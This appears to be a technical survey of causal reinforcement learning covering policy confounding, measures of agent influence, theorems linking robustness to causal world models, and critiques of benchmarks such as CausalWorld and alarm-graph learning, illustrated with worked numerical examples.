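The main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal of that colour and −1 for reaching the other. It can remember the signal, and it always sees where it is. A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. It can then tell from its location what the signal was, so it can forget the signal and still reach the right goal every time.

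When the agent goes to the green goal by following its policy, the reward is always 1. If somebody put the agent there regardless of the signal, and the two colours were equally likely, the average reward would be 0. Suau and colleagues define policy confounding by this kind of difference. The agent's internal summary of the state is confounded if it predicts a different reward or next state when the agent reaches those values by following its policy than when somebody sets the summarised variables by hand.

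Schulte and Poupart's lemma doesn't prevent this problem, because it covers the effect of an action given everything that influenced the action. Here the network has discarded one of those influences because its current policy no longer needs it. A table with a separate entry for every combination of signal and location would avoid the problem, but neural networks learn to ignore inputs that make no difference in training.

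To test for the habit, Suau and colleagues added ice to the maze, which pushed the agent from one path to the other. They trained PPO, which learns only from its current policy's behaviour, and DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning with a replay buffer. Both learned the original maze. In tests on the ice, PPO improved at first and then got worse as it settled into its usual paths, while DQN kept finding the right goal. The same happened in two other small grid worlds.

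DQN avoided the habit because its replay buffer still held experience from when the agent wandered. Cutting the buffer from 100,000 steps to 10,000 led DQN to develop the habit too, unless 10% of its actions stayed random. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also prevented the habit in the maze, but not in Key2Door, a task where the agent must collect a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other.

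*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) finds that the choice of training signal also matters. It uses a version of Key2Door in which the agent can see whether it has the key. The agent nearly always has the key when it is next to the door. The table shows how strongly moving right, into the door, counts in training if the agent summarizes the state by its location alone.

| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of having the key | Q with key | Q without | Advantage with key | Advantage without |
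|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 1 | 0 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 1 | 0 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

An agent that trains on Q strengthens "move right" by the full amount on each of its many visits with the key, and a visit without the key does not weaken it. An agent that trains on the advantage barely strengthens "move right" after a routine success, but a single visit without the key weakens it considerably. The two signals give the same policy gradient when averaged over unlimited data, but they differ in training because it uses small batches, most of which contain no visits without the key.

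In three grid worlds, agents trained on advantages also did well when they had to leave their usual route, while those trained on Q did not. PPO failed in the earlier experiments even though it normally uses advantages. Suau attributes this to most versions of PPO rescaling the advantages in each batch, which removes the difference in size. Rescaling did bring the problem back in Key2Door. All these tasks are tiny and designed to expose the habit, and Suau draws no conclusions about larger ones.

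### Measuring what an agent can influence

Diagrams and exogenous splits describe influence once and for all, but an agent's influence can change from moment to moment. A robot arm can move a block only when it is close enough to touch it. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), measure an agent's influence on one part of the state, *j*, in a particular situation *s*:

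C(s) = MI(s′ⱼ ; a | s)

An action's influence on a part of the state is the mutual information between the action and the next value of that part, which is zero if the action makes no difference. Suppose a robot chooses between pushing a block and waiting with equal probability. If a push always moves the block, and the block never moves otherwise, the action determines what happens and the influence is 1 bit. If a push works only half the time, the influence is about 0.31 bits. If the block is out of reach, the influence is 0.

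The measured influence depends on how the agent chooses its actions, since an agent that always waits would appear to have none. Seitzer and colleagues prove that any one policy that gives every action some chance is enough to detect influence. If the action and the outcome are independent under that policy, they are independent under every policy, and if they are dependent, they are dependent under every other such policy. The researchers therefore calculate the measure for uniformly random actions. A neural network predicts the block's next position for each of 64 sampled actions, and the measure reflects how much the predictions differ.

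Suppose an agent unscrews a random half of the lit warning lamp bulbs. Its influence on the lamp is then 1 bit. Its influence on the reward is 0 bits if the lamp only indicates faults and about 0.4 bits if the lamp causes them. The measure distinguishes the two models only because the data come from an agent that has varied the lamp.

In a simulated task where an arm picks up a block and moves it, the measure had an average precision of 0.96 in detecting when the arm could influence the block. A contact sensor scored 0.77, because it misses moments when the arm is about to touch the block and can already influence it. A method that infers influence from a transformer's attention weights scored 0.44.

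Seitzer and colleagues also used the measure in training. With no reward except its influence on the block, the robot learned within 2,000 episodes to grasp the block, lift it and hold it in the air. When they added the measure to the task's reward as a bonus, the robot reached a 60% success rate about four times as fast. Choosing exploratory actions for their predicted influence roughly doubled the speed of learning. When they more often replayed episodes in which the robot had more influence, it learned 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as it did with a standard method of choosing which experience to replay. This also worked when the block lay on a table that rotated by itself, where it often moved without the robot's help. With all three changes, the robot succeeded 95% of the time after 3,000 episodes.

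The method assumes that the agent sees the full state, already divided into objects. It measures influence over a single step, so it would miss an action that affects the block only through a chain of other objects. It also measures whether the agent could make a difference, not whether a particular action did. An arm that moves away from a block within its reach still counts as influencing the block, because another action would have moved it.

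### Finding out by trying

One reply to the lamp example is that an agent able to vary the lamp can learn what the lamp does. If it unscrewed 100 lit bulbs, about 31 of the machines would earn the reward, not 97. Ordinary Q-learning would then learn the true value of unscrewing a lit bulb, 0.308, without a causal graph. If the agent can't control a variable, it never has to decide how to set it, so it needs to know only what the variable predicts, which V provides.

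This reply is right for an agent choosing among actions it has already tried. It restates the lemma about an agent's own experience, with "unscrew the bulb" as the action. DQN's success in the icy maze also supports the reply, since varied experience was enough to preserve what the agent had learned about the signal.

The agent must record when it changes the lamp itself. Suppose it unscrews half of the lit bulbs but stores only whether the lamp was off and what reward followed. Its records then mix lamps that stayed off with lamps it put out, and V(off) becomes (0.72 + 0.04) ÷ (0.74 + 0.13) = 0.87, which is wrong for both kinds of lamp.

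The agent also has to keep varying things, or at least remember the results. PPO could wander in the maze and did so early in training, but it stopped once it had found a good route. Sometimes the agent could vary something in principle but seldom gets the chance. A robot that moves at random rarely touches the block, which is why a bonus for influence helped so much. Some trials are too harmful to run at all, such as emptying a reservoir to see how a town copes.

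The reply is least useful to someone deciding whether to give an agent a new action. Before the agent has a screwdriver, its records contain no unscrewed bulbs, and its value function assigns 0.973 to every lamp that is off. To find out what unscrewing a bulb would do, that person needs the wiring diagram or an experiment of their own.

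## Causal models and changed environments

Giving an agent a screwdriver changes what it can do, but the environment can also change while the agent's actions stay the same. Suppose a robot on a farm decides whether to pick each fruit. The reward is 1 for picking a ripe fruit, −1 for picking an unripe one, and 0 for leaving a fruit. Half of the fruit has had enough sun. Fruit with enough sun is ripe 80% of the time, and other fruit 20%. Workers put a red sticker on fruit they judge ripe and a green one on the rest, and they are right 90% of the time.

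The stickers are better evidence of ripeness than the sun, so a robot that sees both learns to pick fruit with red stickers, which earns 0.4 per fruit on average. Going by the sun alone would earn 0.3. The robot then moves to a farm where red means "not ready", and only 10% of the fruit with red stickers is ripe. Its rule now loses 0.4 per fruit, while the rule about the sun would still earn 0.3.

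### One mechanism at a time

The probabilities on the first farm are a product with one factor for each mechanism:

P(sun, ripe, sticker) = P(sun) × P(ripe | sun) × P(sticker | ripe)

The move changed only the last factor. The weather and the way fruit ripens are the same on both farms, so a rule that depends only on them keeps working.

The chance that a fruit with a red sticker is ripe depends on all three factors, so a change in any of them can alter it. Suppose the robot stays on the first farm, but a cloudy season leaves only 10% of the fruit with enough sun. The share of ripe fruit falls from 50% to 26%. The workers are as careful as before, yet the chance that a fruit with a red sticker is ripe falls from 0.90 to 0.76.

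A causal model can adapt by relearning only the factors that changed. In the cloudy season, it has to relearn only the share of fruit with enough sun. A model that works backwards from stickers to ripeness has to relearn both how common red stickers are and what each colour implies. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) finds that, with one cause and one effect, the causal model adapts faster by a large factor when the change affects the cause. This advantage depends on changes affecting only a few mechanisms, and a move to another country could change the weather, the variety of fruit and the stickers all at once.

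### What robustness requires

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must know some causes if it copes well enough with enough such changes.

The theorem's setting is a causal influence diagram with one decision and one reward. The agent receives a description of a change to the environment and returns a policy for the changed environment. The allowed changes include fixing a variable at some value, shifting it by a constant, swapping yes for no, and random mixtures of such changes. Each change alters a variable without reference to other variables, so one can describe it without knowing the causal graph. The theorem requires the agent's regret, measured against the best policy for the changed environment, to be at most δ for every allowed change.

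Another condition is that the decision must not influence the variables that the reward depends on. There must also be no single policy that is best under every distribution, since an agent with such a policy would never need to adapt. The variables must include all common causes, though the agent doesn't have to observe them. Whoever reconstructs the model must know the reward function.

Under these conditions, the policies of an agent with zero regret determine the whole causal graph upstream of the reward and all its probabilities. This holds for almost all environments, except in coincidental cases such as a variable that changes how much the reward varies but never its average. If δ is small but not zero, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to δ, and the reconstruction may miss weak arrows. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate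 causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

### Reading the model off the agent's choices

The proof works by finding where the agent changes its mind. Suppose the robot only has to say whether a fruit is ripe, and earns 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. We tell it that every fruit has had enough sun, and it answers "ripe". We tell it that somebody has made every fruit unripe, and it answers "unripe". Then we tell it that the first change happens with probability *q* and the second one otherwise. If *p* is the chance that fruit with enough sun is ripe, the expected rewards are

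answering "ripe": pq

answering "unripe": (1 − p)q + (1 − q) = 1 − pq

The two are equal when *q* = 1/(2*p*). We don't know *p*, but we can try many values of *q* and see where the answer changes. A robot with no regret switches at *q* = 0.625, so *p* = 1/(2 × 0.625) = 0.8.

If we repeat this with fruit that has had too little sun, we find it is ripe 20% of the time. The two probabilities differ, so there is an arrow from sun to ripeness. If we keep the sun fixed and change the stickers, the switching point stays at 0.625, so there is no arrow from stickers to ripeness. The full proof starts with the direct causes of the reward and works back to their causes.

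Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. It recovered the causal structure from the agents' choices alone. They also used the simulations to measure how the procedure's errors depend on regret.

### Which agents the theorem covers

The theorem makes a strong assumption about the agent. The proof identifies the causes of a variable that directly affects the reward by fixing all the other variables in every possible combination, and the agent has to respond well to each one. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are 2¹⁹, or about half a million, combinations for one variable.

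If an agent only has to meet a less demanding standard, the causal model recovered from its choices can have large gaps. The robot that goes by the sun earns 0.3 per fruit whatever the workers do with the stickers. Even with perfect stickers, the best policy would earn only 0.5, so the robot's regret under changes to the stickers is never more than 0.2. Yet its choices contain no information about the stickers. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that some causal relations can't be recovered when the limit on regret is looser, and they expect an agent robust to fewer changes to reveal only part of the model.

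The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* criticises how the agent learns of each change. Real agents have to notice changes with their own senses, but this one receives a description from outside the environment. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one. An agent that can adapt without the description could ignore it if given one, so adapting without it requires all the knowledge that adapting with it does. This argument is sound, but it doesn't show what an agent must work out for itself when it has no description.

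Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that nobody tells which environment it is in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does well in both must have different memories when it reaches that state. Suppose the robot sees a red sticker and doesn't know which farm it is on. Judging by the sticker alone, picking is better than leaving by 0.8 on one farm and worse by 0.8 on the other. If the robot is sure to face this choice, and we ignore discounting, then a regret of at most 0.1 on each farm implies that the distributions of its memory contents on the two farms are at least

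1 − 0.1/0.8 − 0.1/0.8 = 0.75

apart, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The robot must therefore remember something that tells the farms apart, such as how earlier fruit with red stickers turned out.

The theorem assumes that the decision doesn't influence the environment, which is its most serious restriction for reinforcement learning. It covers forecasts, diagnoses and one-off bets, but not an ordinary MDP, in which actions change the state. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction and applies its result to partially observable MDPs. An early version, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives an algorithm that recovers the mechanisms of all the variables except those that the decision affects directly. This exception matters because a reinforcement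 learning agent most needs to know the direct effects of its actions.

The Alignment Forum post also objects to the phrase "world model". The theorem shows that an outsider could reconstruct a causal model from the agent's responses, but not that the agent itself contains and uses a representation of the causes. An enormous table of correct responses would allow the same reconstruction. This limits what one can conclude about how an agent works, but the theorem still constrains training. If the training data fit two causal models, as the records of the warning lamp did, no learning method can guarantee low regret under every change without further assumptions.

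### New goals in the same environment

An agent may also face new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show in *General agents contain world models* that handling new goals requires knowledge too, though of a more limited kind. They define a world model as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its probabilities must not change over time. Goals are sequences of up to *n* steps to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with

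|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with probability 1/2 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when n is 101 and 0.024 when n is 1,001.

The proof again uses the point at which the agent's choice changes. Suppose a robot's gripper holds on to a fruit 70% of the time. We give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways, by making 100 grip attempts with at most *k* successes or by making 100 attempts with more than *k*. Its first action commits it to one of them. A perfect agent chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is 69 or lower and "at most *k*" when *k* is 70 or higher, so we can infer from where it switches that the gripper works about 70% of the time.

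Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent plans only one step ahead, its choices reveal nothing about the size of any single transition probability, even if the agent is perfect. Such an agent can always choose the action most likely to reach a state immediately, and that choice doesn't show how likely the action is to succeed.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training data could handle longer goals, and the average error of the reconstructed model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise, but the method still worked because the agents did well on average.

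Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gives a theorem for this case. It limits only the average regret, δ̄, over the test goals, and allows the agent to choose at random. In one version, the average error is at most about

1.73/√n + 1.5 δ̄

plus a term that shrinks faster than the first. Longer goals reduce the first part but not the second, so this guarantee can't promise an accurate model of the environment if the agent keeps making mistakes. Nayebi also shows that an agent with partial observations must remember whatever distinctions the test goals depend on.

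*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original result to agents that randomise, provided δ is below 1/2. The condition is needed because an agent that knew nothing about the gripper could toss a coin between the two bets and always have at least half of the best possible chance of success. Cifuentes also proves a version that needs far fewer goals, each with only two alternative sequences.

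These results partly depend on the choice of goals. The proof uses goals that amount to questions about probabilities, since anyone who can bet correctly on every value of *k* knows the success rate. Nayebi points out more generally that no such theorem can prove that an agent keeps track of distinctions its goals never test. A robot that does well at ordinary farm work might know much less than the agent in the theorem.

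Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than coping with new goals. An agent that knows P(s′ | s, a) can plan for any goal. But if two parts of the state change together within a single step, those probabilities usually don't show which one influences the other, and the agent needs to know this when someone tampers with one of them. Answering counterfactual questions takes still more knowledge. Nayebi proves that even exact knowledge of P(s′ | s, a) generally doesn't determine the answers, as with the two-lever slot machine.

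### Features whose relation to reward stays the same

Designers who want a robust agent can build in some causal structure. One way is to train in several environments and keep only those features whose relation to the reward is the same in all of them. If φ(s) stands for the features that the agent extracts from the state, the requirement is that

E[r | φ(s), a] is the same in every training environment.

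When the agent makes a sequence of decisions, the probabilities of the next features must also be the same, because the Bellman equation uses both.

Suppose the fruit-picking robot trains on two farms, where the workers' stickers are right 95% and 85% of the time, and then moves to the farm where red means "not ready". The table shows the chance that a fruit is ripe.

| Evidence | Training farm 1 | Training farm 2 | New farm |
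|---|---|---|---|
| Red sticker | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Enough sun | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

If the robot pools its data, it finds that red stickers are right 90% of the time and relies on them. If it compares the farms, it finds that a red sticker's meaning varies from farm to farm but the sun's doesn't, so it relies only on the sun. It then scores 0.1 less per fruit than it would using the stickers on the training farms, where they are more informative, but 0.7 more on the new one.

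The comparison can rule out a non-causal predictor only if that predictor's reliability differs between the training environments. If the stickers had been right 90% of the time on both farms, they would have passed the test as easily as the sun. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues write that a policy based only on causal predictors is inherently robust to shifts between environments, but this holds only while the mechanism that produces the reward stays the same. On a farm with a variety that ripens in the shade, the sun would fail as a guide.

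An agent that learns from camera images isn't given a variable called "sun", so it has to find the features as well as test them. Yamin and colleagues cite work on this problem in block MDPs, where a small hidden state generates rich observations such as images. *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) instead has designers specify a set of causal models that could describe the new environment, and evaluates policies against that set. The designers can therefore use background knowledge to cover changes that never occurred in training.

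### Models of which variables affect which

The other way to build in structure is to learn a model of the environment in which each variable depends only on its direct causes:

P(s′ | s, a) = product over the variables *j* of P(s′ⱼ | direct causes of s′ⱼ)

A greenhouse robot might track ten yes-or-no variables and choose whether to water the soil. A model that treats every combination of values as a separate state has 2,048 state-action pairs. Each pair needs probabilities for 1,024 next states, which makes about two million numbers. If each variable's next value depends only on the action and the current values of at most two variables, 10 × 2³ = 80 numbers are enough.

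Direct causes can be found by testing whether one variable still helps predict another when all the others are known. Suppose that, without watering, wet soil stays wet 80% of the time and dry soil always stays dry. The soil is wet half the time. The gardener tends to run a fan in damp conditions, so it is on 90% of the time when the soil is wet and 10% of the time when it is dry. In these records, the soil is wet at the next step in 72% of cases with the fan on and 8% with it off, as though the fan kept it moist. But soil that is already wet stays wet 80% of the time with or without the fan. Once the soil's current state is known, the fan doesn't improve the prediction, so the model leaves out the arrow from fan to soil.

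If somebody then leaves the fan on permanently, a model that relies on the fan predicts that the soil will be wet 72% of the time, but it is wet only 40% of the time. The causal model's prediction is still right. Time order makes the test easier, since arrows run only from one time step to the next. As with the cup and the bowl, the test also needs records in which the variables don't always change together.

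When a mechanism changes, the agent may not know which one. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) has the agent keep probabilities for the possible changes as well as for the hidden parts of the state. Suppose watering with a working pump makes dry soil wet 90% of the time, and there is a 10% chance that the pump has broken. If the soil is still dry after one watering, the probability of a broken pump rises to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.53. After a second failure, it rises to 0.92. The agent can keep the rest of its model. The paper proves that over a limited number of steps, the value function keeps the mathematical shape that standard planning methods for partially observable MDPs rely on.

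### Learning causal strategies without building them in

Some researchers doubt that designers need to build causal reasoning into an agent. An agent trained on many problems with different causal structures might learn how to discover causes. The theorems above are compatible with this view because they concern what a robust agent must know, regardless of how it came to know it.

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested the idea with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step. In meta-reinforcement learning, ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights over many tasks, until the network can learn a new task within a single episode while its weights stay fixed.

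Each episode had its own causal graph with five variables, one of which was hidden. Every possible arrow had a weight of −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 graphs. The agent had four steps to gather information. In one experiment it could only watch, and in another it could set a variable to 5 at each step and observe the others. On the fifth step the environment set one visible variable to −5, and the agent chose a variable and received its value as the reward. A random choice earns −1.25 on average. Avoiding the variable set to −5 earns 0, and consistently doing better requires knowing what that variable causes.

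Relying on correlations leads to wrong answers in this quiz. Suppose X causes Y with a weight of 1, and both have the same amount of noise. When Y happens to be −5, the best guess for X is −2.5. But when the environment sets Y to −5, X still averages 0. In one example from Dasgupta and colleagues, the trained agent's choice matched the values that follow from an intervention, while the best correlation-based strategy matched the wrong values. The test used 408 graphs that had not appeared in training, even with their variables relabelled. Dasgupta and colleagues report that agents also learned to choose informative interventions and answer counterfactual questions. The counterfactual result doesn't contradict Nayebi's theorem, because all the graphs in the main experiments had linear effects with added noise, so training could teach the network the kind of assumption that counterfactuals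 require.

These agents could practise by acting. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether an agent could learn to experiment just by imitating records of somebody else's experiments. They argue that an expert can first set each variable in turn to see what it affects, then use the results to reach a goal. An imitator can copy these experiments without knowing the causal structure in advance, and running them gives it the same information the expert had.

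In one experiment, a transformer agent learned by behavioural cloning from an expert's episodes with five variables, A to E. In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E, and the agent had to make E as large as possible. It earned close to the best possible reward and matched the expert's choices more closely than four simpler strategies did. One of those strategies repeated whichever intervention had changed the target most, reversing the intervention's direction if necessary. In a second experiment, the agent was shown which five of ten variables mattered and learned to test each of those five once, even when it had never seen that set of five before.

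Imitation works here, unlike in the prize and frog examples, because this expert starts out knowing nothing and everything it finds out is in the records. Lampinen and colleagues found that agents had to be able to intervene during the test, not just watch. The records also contained interventions on many different graphs. The experiment is therefore not evidence that an agent can learn causes from the kind of records the hockey coach had.

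In a harder task with images, some agents also learned to predict written explanations of what was happening. The explanations let them generalise correctly even when two features always occurred together in the training data. As with the markers in the cup-and-bowl experiments, the teacher supplied information that the actions alone didn't contain.

Lampinen and colleagues then tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. Given a prompt with a few examples of experiments, along with explanations and reasoning, it could apply the strategy to new cases. This suggests that text contains enough descriptions of experiments for a model to learn the general idea. But because the prompt demonstrated the strategy, the result doesn't show that the model would experiment without examples.

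Chimera, a more recent agent design described in *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025), combines learning with built-in structure. The agent has a separate causal model that estimates the effects of possible actions from past data. It consults this model before acting, and the model is updated as new data arrive. The model uses a causal forest, which adjusts for recorded common causes and assumes that there are no others. If the past data came from people who acted on something they didn't record, the model's estimates can be wrong in the same way as the hockey coach's conclusion.

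## How causal reinforcement learning has been tested

To check whether a method has found a causal effect, we need to know the effect from another source. In the hockey example, we wrote the equations, so we know that an ordered shot from close range scores a quarter of the time. The coach had only match records and could not have checked the answer. Tests of causal methods range from cases like ours, where the true effect is known, to cases like the coach's, where only recorded data are available.

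| Kind of test | What the experimenters know | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Small invented problem | Every equation | Whether real problems resemble it |
| Standard simulator with a hidden cause or misleading input added | The return of any policy, and what they added | Whether real hidden causes behave like the added one |
| Benchmark built around causal variables | The variables, and often the graph | Whether the agent learned the causes or a shortcut that works as well |
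| Real records | Only what happened | Whether the policy would work if somebody used it |

The gambling task and the Skill and Luck task are invented problems, while the robots with missing sensors are standard simulators with an added hidden cause. Invented problems are good for exposing mistakes, since a method that fails when all its assumptions hold is itself at fault. Success on an invented problem is weaker evidence, because the same people usually choose both the problem and the method.

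### Five uneven comparisons

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues surveyed the field, built eleven small test environments, and compared causal methods with ordinary ones in five studies. The causal methods did better in all five, usually by a wide margin, but the comparisons were uneven.

In the first study, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Four readings describe the cart and the pole. Eight others reveal the best action during training but become noise in the test. Both the ordinary agent and the causal agent were trained with PPO. The ordinary agent received all twelve readings, while the researchers gave the causal agent only the four that describe the cart and the pole. The table shows average returns, out of a possible 500.

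| Pole | Four readings, training | Four readings, test | Twelve readings, training | Twelve readings, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 500 | 500 | 416 | 15 |
| Twice as long | 487 | 487 | 460 | 23 |
| Three times as heavy | 346 | 347 | 490 | 14 |

The ordinary agent lost at least 95% of its return when the shortcut failed, so the study shows how badly a shortcut can mislead an agent. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues removed the shortcuts by hand, so the study doesn't test a way of detecting them. They acknowledge this and present it as a strength, since an agent can't exploit something it never sees. But anyone who already knows which readings will stay useful can leave the others out of any algorithm's input. The training data came from four domains, each with its own version of the shortcut, so the study could have tested a method that compares domains to find the stable readings.

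The second study used four games in which a hidden yes-or-no variable, fixed for each episode, determined the best way to play. The causal agent had a recurrent network that estimated this variable from the episode so far, while the ordinary agent had no memory. The average success rate was 98.7% for the causal agent, 74.7% for the ordinary agent, and 98.6% for an agent given the variable's value.

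The tests lack a comparison with an ordinary agent that has a memory. In the hardest slot-machine game, the agent gets twelve hints about the hidden variable, each of which is wrong 45% of the time. A majority vote over the hints would be right only 63% of the time, yet the network identified the variable every time. It also received the actions and rewards, so it probably identified the variable from which actions were rewarded, as any agent with a memory could.

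In the third study, the agents learned to set doses, prices and advertising bids from confounded records. The causal policy received a noisy measurement of the hidden cause, which the ordinary policy did not, and earned about 65% more. The ordinary policy could have used the measurement as another input, so the study shows the value of the measurement but not of a causal method for using it.

The other two studies have similar weaknesses. One adapted agents to distorted images and improved the return in a driving game from −43.0 to −13.1, but it compared agents that had extra training on the distorted images with agents that had none. The other found that explanations from a learned model varied 82% less between similar situations than random explanations did. An explanation that never changed would have varied even less, so this result doesn't show that the model's explanations are correct.

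Da Costa Cunha and colleagues recommend comparing causal methods with strong baselines, such as ordinary agents trained on deliberately varied data, but they report no such comparison in any of the five studies.

### Changing one property at a time

*CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark that doesn't favour any particular method. A simulated robot with three fingers moves blocks to fill a goal shape, and its score is the share of the shape's volume that the blocks fill. The experimenter can change gravity, friction, colours, and each block's size, mass and position, separately or together.

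Each variable has two ranges, A and B. Floor friction, for example, runs from 0.3 to 0.6 in A and from 0.6 to 0.8 in B. An experimenter can train an agent on range A and then move one variable to range B. If the agent fails, the experimenter knows which variable caused the failure. This is much harder with Atari games, because nobody knows how much one game has in common with another.

Ahmed and colleagues tested three standard algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3 (another method for continuous control), on four tasks: pushing a block, lifting one, carrying one over a barrier and stacking two. They trained each algorithm on each task under three regimes. In the first, every episode began the same way; in the second, the goal's position and orientation changed between episodes; and in the third, all the variables changed. Five runs of each combination produced 180 agents.

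The algorithms learned the three single-block tasks when training conditions were not too varied, but only with a hand-designed reward that guided them towards the goal. None learned to stack two blocks. They only pushed the lower block into place, so their scores on that task stayed below 0.5. When every variable changed between episodes, the algorithms rarely learned anything useful, even after 100 million steps.

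Each agent then went through 12 test protocols of 200 episodes, which varied different properties. In the pushing task, agents from the first regime coped with new starting positions for the block but not with new goals, while agents from the second regime coped with both. The agents were therefore robust mainly to the changes they had experienced in training.

The third regime may have failed because the agents needed more training, or because no single policy works for every combination of properties. The agents couldn't observe the properties that changed, so they couldn't simply choose a different policy for heavy blocks. The theorem about robust agents and causal models avoids this difficulty because it assumes somebody tells the agent what has changed.

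None of the three algorithms builds a causal model, so these results are a baseline for causal methods but don't show whether such methods help. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) evaluates a causal method on the same 12 protocols. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists two other methods whose designers used the benchmark to test transfer to new tasks. *Exploring CausalWorld* (2024) examines how changes to the environment and the order of training affect transfer, and says that earlier users of the benchmark had not made this question a main aim.

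A causal method that scored well on CausalWorld would show that it can handle the changes tested, but it might still have no causal model, since varied training can make an ordinary agent robust too. Testing for a causal model requires questions about which variables affect which.

### Models that predict well and plan badly

In *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) asked whether networks can learn causes from images. Their first environment contains blocks of different weights, and a heavier block can push a lighter one. In one version, darker blocks are heavier. In another, colour doesn't directly show weight, but each shape always has the same rank by weight.

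They compared four kinds of network that predict the result of an action. An autoencoder and a variational autoencoder compress the whole image into one representation. A graph neural network represents each object separately and models how pairs of objects interact. A modular network also represents each object separately, and it gives each object its own small network to predict that object's next state from all the others.

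The researchers scored each model on its predictions and its usefulness for control. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the true state than to any other state in a large collection. In the control test, the goal was to move the blocks into an arrangement that ten random moves could produce. A planning method used the model to predict the result of every possible move, then chose the move whose predicted result was closest to the target. With the true results instead of predictions, this method reached the target 98% of the time, so it was good enough for the task.

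The table shows results with three blocks. Some networks were trained to reconstruct images, and others used contrastive learning, in which they learned to tell the true next state from a wrong one.

| Version | Network and training | Correct prediction, ten steps ahead | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour shows weight | Modular, contrast | 91% | 7% |
| Colour shows weight | Graph, contrast | 72% | 66% |
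| Shape shows weight | Autoencoder, images | 91% | 18% |
| Shape shows weight | Modular, contrast | 66% | 70% |

In both versions, the network that predicted better was much worse at control. The results also varied widely between runs. The graph network's success rate of 66% had a spread of 43 percentage points. With five blocks whose colour showed their weight, no network reached more than about 1% of the targets.

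Ke and colleagues found one reason why prediction scores can mislead. Their second environment has five objects that change colour. An action sets one object's colour, and the objects that this one affects, directly or indirectly, then take new colours at random, with probabilities that depend on the colours of their direct causes. At first, each episode placed the objects in new positions, and the models scored almost perfectly on prediction but were very poor at control.

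The models had relied on object positions. Two states in the collection almost never had objects in the same positions, so a model could identify the right state from positions alone, without learning anything about the causal graph. When the researchers kept the positions the same in every episode, the scores fell sharply. For objects that affected each other in a chain, the best network then predicted the next state correctly only 17% of the time.

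Ke and colleagues conclude that existing models can't learn even small causal graphs well. The score of 17% probably makes the models look worse than they are, because the colours are random. If an action changes the first object in the chain, and each of the other four takes its most likely colour 70% of the time, even a model that knew the graph perfectly would predict all four colours correctly only 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

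They also conclude that separate representations for objects help models learn causes, and that modular networks do best on larger graphs. The first claim has good support, since the two networks with separate representations generally did better at control than the other two. The evidence for the second is mixed. Modular networks did best at control in the colour-changing environment, but graph networks beat them in some of the block tasks. The two kinds of network also differ in several ways, and neither produces a causal graph to compare with the true one.

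### Learning a graph by clearing alarms

A method that produces a graph can be tested more directly. In a telephone network, one fault can set off a cascade of alarms, and engineers want to fix the fault at its source. *Learning by Doing* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) simulates such a network with 50 devices and 18 types of alarm. Each of the agent's 900 possible actions clears one type of alarm on one device. The agent earns more reward for removing a large share of the remaining alarms and loses reward as the episode goes on.

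The method alternates between learning the causal graph and using it. If clearing alarm *i* changes alarm *j*, the method infers that *i* causes *j*, directly or through other alarms. It then removes arrows that don't improve the graph's fit to the data enough. To choose an action, the method identifies which active alarms are most likely to be root causes and blocks every action except clearing those alarms. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO then chooses among the remaining actions.

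In the simulator, 94 arrows connect the alarm types. Precision is the share of proposed arrows that are correct, recall is the share of true arrows that the method finds, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Graph | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from 2,000 observations | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
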